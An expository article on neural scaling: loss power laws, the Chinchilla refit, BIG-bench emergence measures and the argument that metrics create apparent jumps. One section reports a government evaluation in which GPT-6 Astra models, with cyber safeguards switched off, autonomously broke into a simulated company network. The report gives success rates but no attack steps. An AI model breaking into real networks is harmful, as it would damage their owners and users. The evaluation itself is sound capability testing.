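# Smooth versus abrupt performance gains from scaling neural networks

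## Background: scale, loss and what counts as a jump

Neural scaling is the relation between the resources used to train a neural network and how well the network performs. Its best-studied case is the large language model, a network that learns from text to predict what comes next. As developers train larger models on more text, the average error of the predictions falls along a smooth curve that a short formula can describe. Yet scores on particular tests, such as adding three-digit numbers, sometimes stay near zero across several model sizes and then rise steeply. Researchers disagree about how much of this rise comes from changes in the networks and how much comes from the methods of scoring and plotting the results. Several mechanisms can produce gradual or sudden gains, and telling them apart requires a few terms.

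### What training does

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The parameters start as random numbers, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts them in repeated steps. In each step, the computer draws a small random batch of text, measures how badly the network predicts it, calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce the error, and moves them all slightly. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained most of their models for 250,000 steps, with 512 passages of 1,024 tokens in each batch. They used Adam, a common variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each parameter.

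The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if the network was certain and right, 0.69 if it gave the right token a probability of one half, and 2.30 if it gave it a tenth. The unit is the nat, the equivalent of the bit for natural logarithms. The average over a large body of text is the pre-training loss. Guessing evenly among the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary that Kaplan and colleagues used would give a loss of 10.8 nats, so a network with a loss near 2 has already learned a great deal.

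Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND operations. "Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the amount of data or the amount of compute.

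A smooth pre-training loss curve does not imply smooth task scores. To get a task score, an evaluator gives the model questions that test a specific ability (a downstream task) and applies a metric, a rule that turns the answers into a score, often the share that are exactly right. Pre-training loss is an average over every token in the text, and few tokens depend on any one skill. If an ability matters for one token in ten thousand, it can go from absent to perfect while the average loss falls by less than a thousandth of a nat. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, describes progress on individual tasks as "more choppy" than progress in prediction.

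### The power laws for loss

Kaplan and colleagues gave the smooth curve its first widely used form. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (leaving out those that merely encode the vocabulary and word positions) and found that, when data and training time are ample, the loss follows a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N_c is a fitted constant. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, whatever the starting size, and increasing it tenfold multiplies the loss by 0.84. Similar laws hold for data and compute. The formula implies that the loss approaches zero as the number of parameters grows without limit. Kaplan and colleagues knew this could not be right, since text is never wholly predictable, but they saw no sign of the curve flattening in their data.

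The version in common use since comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. The constant E is the loss of an ideal predictor, the part of natural text that nobody could foresee. A/N^α is the price of finite size: even a perfectly trained network with N parameters can only approximate the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the price of finite training, because the network takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text and stops before it has got everything out of its parameters.

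Suppose the training data stay fixed at 300 billion tokens, a typical amount for large models around 2021, while the number of parameters grows tenfold and then tenfold again.

| Parameters | E | Size term | Data term | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.69 | 0.354 | 0.251 | 2.295 |
| 10 billion | 1.69 | 0.162 | 0.251 | 2.103 |
| 100 billion | 1.69 | 0.074 | 0.251 | 2.015 |

Each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the size term by 10^−0.34, or about 0.46, and leaves the other terms unchanged. The first increase lowers the loss by 0.192 nats and the second by only 0.088. The geometric mean probability that the model gives to the right token rises from 10.1 to 12.2 to 13.3 per cent. Under this formula, the loss falls smoothly, without jumps, as parameters are added, but it cannot fall below 1.94 without more data.

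The published constants need a correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the colours of the dots in a published figure, refitted the formula and got E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. The original paper had rounded its exponents too coarsely, and the program that searched for the best constants had stopped before it found them. The correction hardly changes the example above, where the first tenfold increase now lowers the loss by 0.197 nats, but it greatly changes how best to divide compute between model size and training text. For a model of the size that Hoffmann and colleagues later built, the original constants imply about 70 tokens of training text per parameter, and the corrected ones imply about 20.

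Hoffmann and colleagues also used a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter in practice, based on two other estimation methods. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most new compute into model size, so that ten times the budget would train a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each, and traced part of the disagreement to Kaplan's use of one training length and one step-size schedule for all models. They tested their rule by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as the earlier Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows algebraically that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays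 nearly constant across budgets because the two exponents are nearly equal. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the formula, but notes that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget; developers who want a small model that costs less to run train it on far more.

The scaling law summarizes existing measurements very well, but it is not known how far it holds beyond the models used to fit it. Hoffmann and colleagues themselves saw a slight bend in the best loss attainable for a given amount of compute, which a pure power law would not have. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original runs well but predicts held-out larger runs less and less accurately as the gap in compute widens. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out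 that there is no agreed explanation of why cross-entropy should follow a power law at all.

### Steep, discontinuous, unpredicted

Writers call a gain sharp, sudden, discontinuous or emergent, and often mean different things by the same word. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Taken literally, this definition doesn't specify how quickly the ability appears as models grow. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) explains that in the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when it permits a new and more compact description of the whole, such as the one fluid dynamics gives of a mass of molecules. Such a property need not appear abruptly. Describing the shape of a gain requires separate answers to four questions: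 how steep the rise is, whether it is literally a discontinuity, whether anyone could have predicted it, and what the horizontal axis measures.

How steep a gain looks depends on how the axis for model size is drawn. If every extra billion parameters adds half a point to a test score, the scores form a straight line on an ordinary axis. On a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies the size by ten, the same scores look nearly flat and then rise sharply, because models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters score 0.5, 5 and 50. The axis can also change how real data look. Krakauer and colleagues cite results for three-digit addition in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. On an ordinary axis the gain appears to slow, from 1 point per billion parameters between the two smaller models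 to 0.44 between the two larger ones. On a logarithmic axis it appears to accelerate, from 21 points per tenfold increase in size to 64.

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replies that some of the reported gains still show a spike on a linear axis, between 7 and 13 billion parameters in one case, and that a logarithmic axis suits the way developers build models. Google's PaLM family, for instance, came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. This is a good reason to use a logarithmic axis, but a steep curve on it shows a large gain each time scale is multiplied by a given factor, not each time a given amount is added. A logarithmic axis can also make a slow trend look faster than it is. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that the compute line in Kaplan and colleagues' plots looks straight and steady, even though halving the loss takes about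 a million times more compute.

Calling a curve discontinuous is a stronger claim than calling it steep. A curve is discontinuous at a point if a gap remains there however closely one approaches from either side. Parameter counts are whole numbers, so the nearest equivalent is a large difference in score between models of almost the same size, and nobody trains models that close together. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), had access to GPT-3 models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, and they had no observations in between. A step, a ramp and an S-shaped curve can all pass through the same four points, so no statistical analysis of those points can show which is correct. Schaeffer and his co-authors list this thin sampling of large models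 among the causes of apparent jumps.

Wei largely concedes the point, agreeing that it would be odd if a model with 1,000,000 parameters guessed at random and one with 1,000,001 got 90 per cent right. He still finds it notable that scores stay flat below some size and then rise, so that anyone extrapolating from the flat part would miss the rise. This is a fair reply, but he has dropped the claim that the gains are discontinuous and argues instead that they are unpredictable.

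A gain can be steep and still predictable. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) offers the analogy of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jumps grows steadily with practice, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply over a short period. A coach could predict that rise by measuring the height of the jumps, but not by recording only hits and misses. A slow improvement can also be unexpected if nobody knew when it would begin. Predictability therefore depends on what a forecaster has measured, and it can change when someone thinks of a better measurement. CSET notes that researchers devised the smoother scores for tasks like arithmetic only after they had seen the jumps, which leaves open whether anyone could have used such scores to predict them.

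The shape of a gain can also change considerably with the quantity on the horizontal axis. Parameter count is the most familiar choice and perhaps the least informative. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven points with a quarter of the parameters, so plotting these two models against size shows ability falling as size grows. Compute does not separate them, since they had the same budget. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), use pre-training loss instead. They define an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it, a definition quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). In the worked example, going from 10 to 100 billion parameters lowers loss by only 0.088 nats, so a score that climbs over that range looks gradual against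 size and abrupt against loss.

A plot against training time follows one network, whereas a plot against model size compares networks that started from different random weights. Sudden changes also occur during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) distinguishes abrupt learning, in which the training loss plateaus and then drops, from grokking, in which performance on unseen examples improves suddenly long after the training loss has settled. An abrupt gain over training time need not produce one across model sizes, or vice versa.

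### Many networks that fit the same data

The loss formula gives the average error of a larger network but not which function the network has learned. Four more terms are useful for discussing that function. A network is overparameterised if it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data exactly. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) defines this as having more parameters than the number of training examples multiplied by the number of outputs for each. Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly. An overparameterised network can typically do this in infinitely many ways, and *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (Varma and Hassibi, 2025) stresses that these solutions differ in how well they handle new data. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to reach some of these solutions rather than others that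 fit equally well. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) distinguishes this tendency, which nobody designed and which only selects among equally good fits, from regularisation, which deliberately gives up some fit in return for simplicity. Early stopping means ending training before the training loss reaches its minimum.

A model with two weights can illustrate all four. It predicts y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example, x = (1, 1) with y = 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 interpolate this example, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (101, −99). For the new input (1, 0), these three solutions predict 1, 2 and 101. The training example gives no reason to prefer one of them. But gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero changes them by equal amounts at every step, because x₁ and x₂ are equal in the example, so it ends at (1, 1). With early stopping it might end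 at (0.8, 0.8), which predicts 1.6 for the training example instead of 2.

Large language models do not match this picture exactly. Chinchilla had 20 training tokens for every parameter and went through most of its text about once, so it was not overparameterised in the strict sense and could not interpolate. The theory of interpolation applies more directly to image classifiers and to small networks trained on puzzles. Selection still matters for language models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly* reports that, at one fixed scale, whether an ability has appeared varies with the random seed, the number that fixes a run's initial weights and other random choices.

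These ideas are relevant to sudden gains because many solutions can fit the training data, and what a larger network learns depends on which one training selects. A network can fit the sums in its training data by storing the answers or by learning to carry digits. Both give the same training loss, but only carrying works on new sums. If a larger size or a longer run causes training to select carrying instead of storage, the score on new sums can jump while the training loss barely changes. If the network learns the procedure in stages, first for sums without a carry and later for the rest, the score can rise gradually.

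## Sudden gains reported on individual tasks

The debate over sudden gains began in 2022, when researchers compared scores on individual tasks with the smooth loss curve and found that many did not follow it. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that a developer can forecast how far the loss will fall in a larger model, but not which abilities the model will gain. They compared this to the weather, where daily conditions are harder to predict than seasonal averages because single data points vary more than a broad average.

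Their evidence was three published results. The first was the steep rise in three-digit addition by OpenAI's GPT-3, described above. The second was on MMLU, where Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent (guessing gives 25) and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60. The third came from a series of Google models that write short computer programs. The share of programs that solved a given problem rose from 6 to 13 per cent between 68 and 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous two orders of magnitude in model size.

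The program-writing result is weaker evidence of a jump than it looks, because the score roughly doubled while the model size doubled. A steady gain of about 0.09 of a point per billion parameters would produce the same result, and it would look abrupt only if model size were plotted on a logarithmic axis. The MMLU result is limited because the Gopher series has no model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters.

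Ganguli and colleagues were mainly worried about safety. A harmful ability might be missing from every small model a developer examines but present in the large model it releases.

### BIG-bench and its two scores

Srivastava and colleagues (2022) tested models with millions to hundreds of billions of parameters on far more tasks. Their benchmark, BIG-bench, had 450 authors at 132 institutions and contained 204 tasks in linguistics, mathematics, common-sense reasoning, science and other fields, according to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), whose author contributed to the benchmark.

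To sort so many curves, they defined two scores, which Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, also use. Order the models by size and call the change in score from each model to the next a step. Then

linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

Here I is the highest score minus the lowest, made negative if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest does. One huge step raises the mean a lot but hardly affects the median, so a curve that is flat except for one jump has low linearity and high breakthroughness.

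*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives an example in which four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, a total gain of 85 points in steps of 5, 10 and 70. Breakthroughness is the total gain divided by the median step, 10, which gives 8.5. Linearity is the total gain divided by the root mean square of the steps, 40.9, which gives 2.1. If the 85 points came in three equal steps, both scores would be 3.

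On these measures, tasks that depend mostly on knowledge or memory improved gradually, while tasks that require several steps or use a brittle metric tended to show breakthroughs. Berti and colleagues list several tasks with high breakthroughness, including detecting figures of speech, identifying chemical elements and a modified form of arithmetic. They add that the leaps disappeared when scoring gave partial credit. This observation grew into the main objection to emergent abilities.

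Breakthroughness is a rough guide to how abrupt a gain is. The formula uses the order of the models but not their sizes, so a jump between two models counts the same whether the second is twice as large or forty times as large. It is also very sensitive to tiny differences between scores near zero. Five models that score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 43 per cent have a breakthroughness of 43. If the middle three scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 instead, breakthroughness would be 430, although the two curves would look almost the same on a plot.

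### The catalogue of emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* defines an emergent ability as one that is absent in small models and present in large ones, and most later work uses this definition. The paper adds that scores stay near random up to some threshold of scale and then rise well above random. It calls this a phase transition, a term from physics for changes such as freezing.

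Wei and his co-authors took their results from earlier publications on OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and a family of models from Anthropic. They plotted most scores against training compute, with one point per model. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the evaluator puts a few solved examples before the question and does no further training. The table compares neighbouring models on either side of five reported jumps.

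| Task | Family | Last model near chance (parameters, FLOP) | First model well above chance (parameters, FLOP) | Ratio of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion, 1.2×10^22 | 13 billion, 2.3×10^22 | 1.9 |
| The same arithmetic | LaMDA | 29 billion, 2.3×10^22 | 68 billion, 1.2×10^23 | 5.2 |
| TruthfulQA (answering questions truthfully) | Gopher | 7.1 billion, 1.3×10^22 | 280 billion, 5.5×10^23 | 43 |
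| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7.1 billion, 8.5×10^21 | 70 billion, 5.6×10^23 | 66 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion, 2.9×10^23 | 540 billion, 2.5×10^24 | 8.7 |

The catalogue gives the scale of the first successful model as the scale at which an ability emerges, but the threshold could lie anywhere between that model and the next smaller one tested. These two models differ in scale by a factor of two for GPT-3's arithmetic and a factor of 66 for Chinchilla's MMLU score. Compute alone does not determine the threshold. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model and the 29-billion-parameter LaMDA model used almost exactly the same amount of compute, but only the GPT-3 model could do the arithmetic.

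Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is the best example of an unforeseen gain. Given one solved example, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the next-token training objective was the cause, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. Chinchilla also stayed at chance. But PaLM, which has the same one-directional design, rose above chance at 540 billion parameters. The 62-billion- and 540-billion-parameter PaLM models were both trained on 780 billion tokens, so the amount of text cannot explain the gain between them.

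The catalogue also includes techniques that help only models above a certain scale. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps, beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only in models trained with at least about 10^23 FLOP. Training a model to write its working in a "scratchpad" helped with eight-digit addition from 9×10^19 FLOP, in a model with 40 million parameters. Thresholds across the whole catalogue span a factor of about 28,000, so these gains do not all appear at one scale.

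Two of the authors also sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by eye. They judged 67, about a third, to be emergent, 58 to improve smoothly and 45 to be flat, meaning no model beat chance. The other 40 fitted none of these groups, for instance because they had too few questions. The authors acknowledge that the labels depend on what counts as "near random". The labels also do not always match breakthroughness. Berti and colleagues list the chemical-elements task as a breakthrough, but it is labelled smooth here.

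It is hard to say which kinds of task improve suddenly. The highest shares of emergent tasks were in analogical reasoning, word-sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Arithmetic and mathematics had relatively low shares, even though arithmetic provided some of the first examples. Performance on many multi-step tasks was still flat. This fits poorly with the idea that sudden gains occur mainly on problems with many steps, although some of the flat tasks may have needed larger models than existed in 2022.

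### The authors' own caveats

Wei and colleagues expected better data, architectures and training methods to lower the thresholds at which abilities emerge, and had evidence that this was already happening. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, even though PaLM had used less compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that training PaLM on more code and more languages than LaMDA may have helped, as may splitting numbers into separate digits. All 14 tasks are among the 42 that they class as emerging only with PaLM, so greater scale cannot fully explain the gains on a third of those tasks.

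Training methods lowered the model size needed for other gains. In one early experiment, fine-tuning on written instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only much larger ones. Soon afterwards, other researchers got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose answers people preferred to those of much larger models.

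The second caveat is that models can improve before their task scores jump. Wei and his co-authors measured the cross-entropy loss of LaMDA models on the correct answers to six emergent BIG-bench tasks. The loss was already falling in models up to about 27 billion parameters, whose scores were still close to random. They wrote that this did not explain why the scores eventually rose or make it possible to predict when they would.

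A model's loss can fall without the model getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss fell for both correct and incorrect answers because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. For example, a model that gives the right one of two options a probability of 0.999 half the time and 0.001 the other half has an average loss of 3.45 nats. A model that always gives each option a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats but chooses no better. In the LaMDA results, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers separated only at a larger scale, where accuracy also rose substantially.

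Larger samples have since shown smoother gains. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks in two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models. This is good evidence against a size threshold shared by all models, but it does not rule out jumps within a model family. If each family jumps at a different size, as GPT-3 and LaMDA did on arithmetic, the average over many families will rise gradually.

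### A test network in 2026

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported an even starker contrast between models on its hardest cyber range. The range, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network that a model must break into without human help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

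The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not apply to the public versions. It planted no weaknesses in the network, which had automated defences but no staff watching for intruders. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, but no login credentials. The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most corporate ones, with no cloud systems or real users.

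The change from no successes to 12 in 12 runs exaggerates the difference in ability, because success on the range is all or nothing. The institute notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older model had some success in a broader test, solving 34 of 226 security challenges (15 per cent), while GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38 per cent). The 12 successes also do not prove that GPT-6 Astra is perfectly reliable, since a model that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of the same result.

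Progress also continued after the success rate reached its ceiling. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had the same success rate, but according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

These results don't show how much of the gain came from scale, because the comparison orders three successive products by release date, not by parameters or training compute. OpenAI says its alignment improvements in GPT-6 Astra ranged from what went into the pre-training data to how answers were graded during reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good outputs. Those changes may have had little effect on hacking ability, but they show that OpenAI altered more than size between generations. The models may also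 belong to different price tiers, since Thesis9 calls Sol OpenAI's cheaper line.

To isolate the effect of scale, a developer would have to train models of several sizes on the same kind of data with the same methods, then test them with the same tools, prompts, and time and token limits. The PaLM family came closer to this than the OpenAI models do, though it had only three sizes. The 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on the range can't substitute for models of other sizes, because they all used the same trained network. They measure how reliably that network succeeds, not whether a second training run at the same scale would have produced a network that could succeed.

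## How the choice of score makes gains look gradual or sudden

A test that gives credit only for complete success can make steady improvement look like a jump. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that this explains many emergent abilities. In their view, a network's outputs improve smoothly as the network grows, and the scoring rule creates the sudden rise.

### From a smooth loss to a steep score

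Their argument starts with a single token. Suppose that the loss on the tokens of the right answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^−a

where c and a are positive constants. Loss is −ln p, so the probability of producing the right token is

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^−a)

which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose the answer has L tokens and the evaluator gives credit only if all of them are right, a metric called exact match. If every token has the same chance p of being right, independently of the others, then

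exact match ≈ p^L = exp(−L(N/c)^−a)

A more lenient metric, token edit distance, counts the tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. Its expected value is about L(1 − p), so it falls in a straight line as p rises. For five-token answers, the same improvement looks very different on the two metrics.

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token (nats) | All five right | Expected wrong tokens |
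|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy p from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one wrong token from the average answer, as does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9, but the first increase adds 14 points to exact match and the second adds 42.

According to the formula, a larger L moves the whole exact-match curve to the right on a logarithmic axis for model size but leaves its shape unchanged, so longer answers do not make the rise steeper. Gains on longer answers look more abrupt because the flat lower end of the curve falls among the model sizes that developers test. For a single token, the flat part lies at much smaller sizes.

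At its steepest, the curve rises by about 85a percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, where a is the power law's exponent. With a = 0.34, the value Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for text as a whole, that is 29 points. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose by an average of 64 points per tenfold increase between 13 and 175 billion parameters, which would require an exponent of about 0.9. The scoring rule can therefore explain why early progress was invisible, but the rise was this steep only because the loss on sums fell much faster than the loss on ordinary text. This is compatible with the argument of Schaeffer and his co-authors, which uses the power law as an illustration and requires only smooth improvement.

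The formula also assumes that the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. Evaluators often use greedy decoding instead, which takes the most probable token every time. A right token with a probability of 0.28 is then always chosen if every other token is less probable, and never chosen if one is more probable, so the loss alone does not determine the result. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, measured how often the right token ranks first. Across 24 models from four families, the negative logarithm of that share followed a power law in model size about as closely as the loss does. Raising the share to the power of the number of tokens gives the same S-shaped curve as before. But the fitted exponent was below 0.1, so the curve rises by less than 9 percentage points per tenfold increase in size. Ordinary text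 therefore provides no example of a steep jump under greedy decoding either.

### Dependent errors and small test sets

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a model has a 0.9 chance of getting each token right on the easy ones and a 0.5 chance on the hard ones. Its average p is 0.7, so the formula predicts 17 per cent exact match for five-token answers, but the true figure is 31 per cent. In the extreme case, a model either carries out the whole procedure correctly or gets every token wrong. Exact match then equals p and can jump only if p does.

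Errors can also make long tasks harder than the formula predicts. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. On each turn, the models had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. A model that was 99 per cent accurate on every turn would have an even chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake, but the best of these models, with 32 billion parameters, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns.

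To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the record contained no errors, and it fell further as they inserted more errors. Inserting more errors did not lower the accuracy of models trained to write out their reasoning first. The chance of success at each step therefore depends on how long the task has lasted and on earlier errors, so a single value of p can't describe a long task accurately.

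Small test sets can also hide gains, because a score on a 100-question test can't fall between 0 and 1 per cent. If p is 0.3, a model gets all five tokens right about once in 411 attempts and has a 78 per cent chance of scoring zero on such a test. A model with p = 0.1 is much worse, but it will almost certainly score zero too, so the two models will probably look the same on a plot.

Evaluators can measure very low success rates by using more questions or by letting the model try each question many times. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) sampled answers until one passed, up to about 100,000 times per question, and estimated the success rate as the number of passes divided by the number of attempts. Small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around one in 100,000, and these rates improved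 steadily with size. The method works only when random guessing almost never succeeds. On a question with four options, guessing is right a quarter of the time, which hides such small differences.

### Testing the argument on arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested their explanation by asking the four GPT-3 models then available to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. As the models got larger, exact-match scores on four- and five-digit answers stayed near zero and then rose steeply. Under token edit distance, the same answers improved steadily. With a larger test set, every model scored above chance even under exact match. As the formula predicts, each additional digit in the answer lowered exact match by roughly the same factor and raised edit distance by roughly the same amount.

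Only the metric changed, so this is strong evidence that the metric shaped the curves. It is weaker evidence that the underlying improvement was smooth, because the two largest models were far apart in size.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" next looked for a pattern across BIG-bench. If networks change abruptly, jumps should appear under most reasonable metrics for a given task, but if the metrics are responsible, jumps should be concentrated under a few of them. The breakthroughness formula described above showed possible jumps under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities in a list that Wei had labelled by hand. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model's most probable option is right and 0 otherwise.

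These figures support the argument less than they seem to. The 92 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the tasks used those two metrics. If that share was also 92 per cent, the jumps were no more common under these metrics than under others. In addition, several of the 39 metrics measure properties such as gender bias, where nobody would look for an emerging ability.

Rescoring is a better test, and "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" applies it to Google's LaMDA models. On tasks where multiple-choice grade shows a jump, the paper switches to the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the right answer. The jumps disappear, though other researchers later disputed what the new curves meant. The paper also warns that some jumps may occur by chance, because BIG-bench's 220 or more tasks, about 40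 metrics and about 10 model families allow some 88,000 combinations.

In "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023), Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in networks that process images, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. They first used networks that compress and reconstruct photographs, whose average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of reconstructions with an error below a suitably chosen cutoff, that share stayed near zero and then rose sharply. They produced a similar effect in networks that classify handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a set correctly.

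The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form of this effect. A model has a continuous score Z, and its test score is the probability that Z exceeds some threshold. When Z varies little from question to question, a small rise in its average can move most questions past the threshold at once, so the test score jumps. The more Z varies, the more gradually the test score rises.

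The image experiments show that a metric can create a jump where the underlying improvement is smooth, but they can't show how many published jumps arose this way. Schaeffer and his co-authors write that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that only some of the reported ones appear to result from how performance was analyzed.

### Wrong options and opposite trends

A multiple-choice question requires only one choice, so errors do not multiply as they do in a long answer. The score can still change abruptly, because an evaluator typically takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability as the model's choice. Suppose that across three successively larger models the probability of the right option rises from 0.10 to 0.20 to 0.30, while that of the most probable wrong option rises from 0.12 to 0.22 to 0.25. The probability of the right option rises steadily,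 but the scores are 0, 0 and 1.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how a model's probabilities are turned into an accuracy score, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they started with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right option, out of everything it could write. They then rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to 1, and finally checked whether the right option had the highest probability.

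They measured how closely each of these quantities followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the initial log-probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. After rescaling, only 40 per cent of the questions had a correlation that high, and accuracy followed compute even less closely. The Brier score, which is continuous but also depends on the wrong options, was hardly better than the rescaled probability.

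Whether a multiple-choice answer counts as right depends partly on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. In an example from Schaeffer and colleagues, a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.4. If it divides the rest evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the answer counts as right. If the remaining 0.6 all goes to one wrong option, the answer counts as wrong. Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them is close enough in probability to compete with the right option, so the gains and losses need not cancel.

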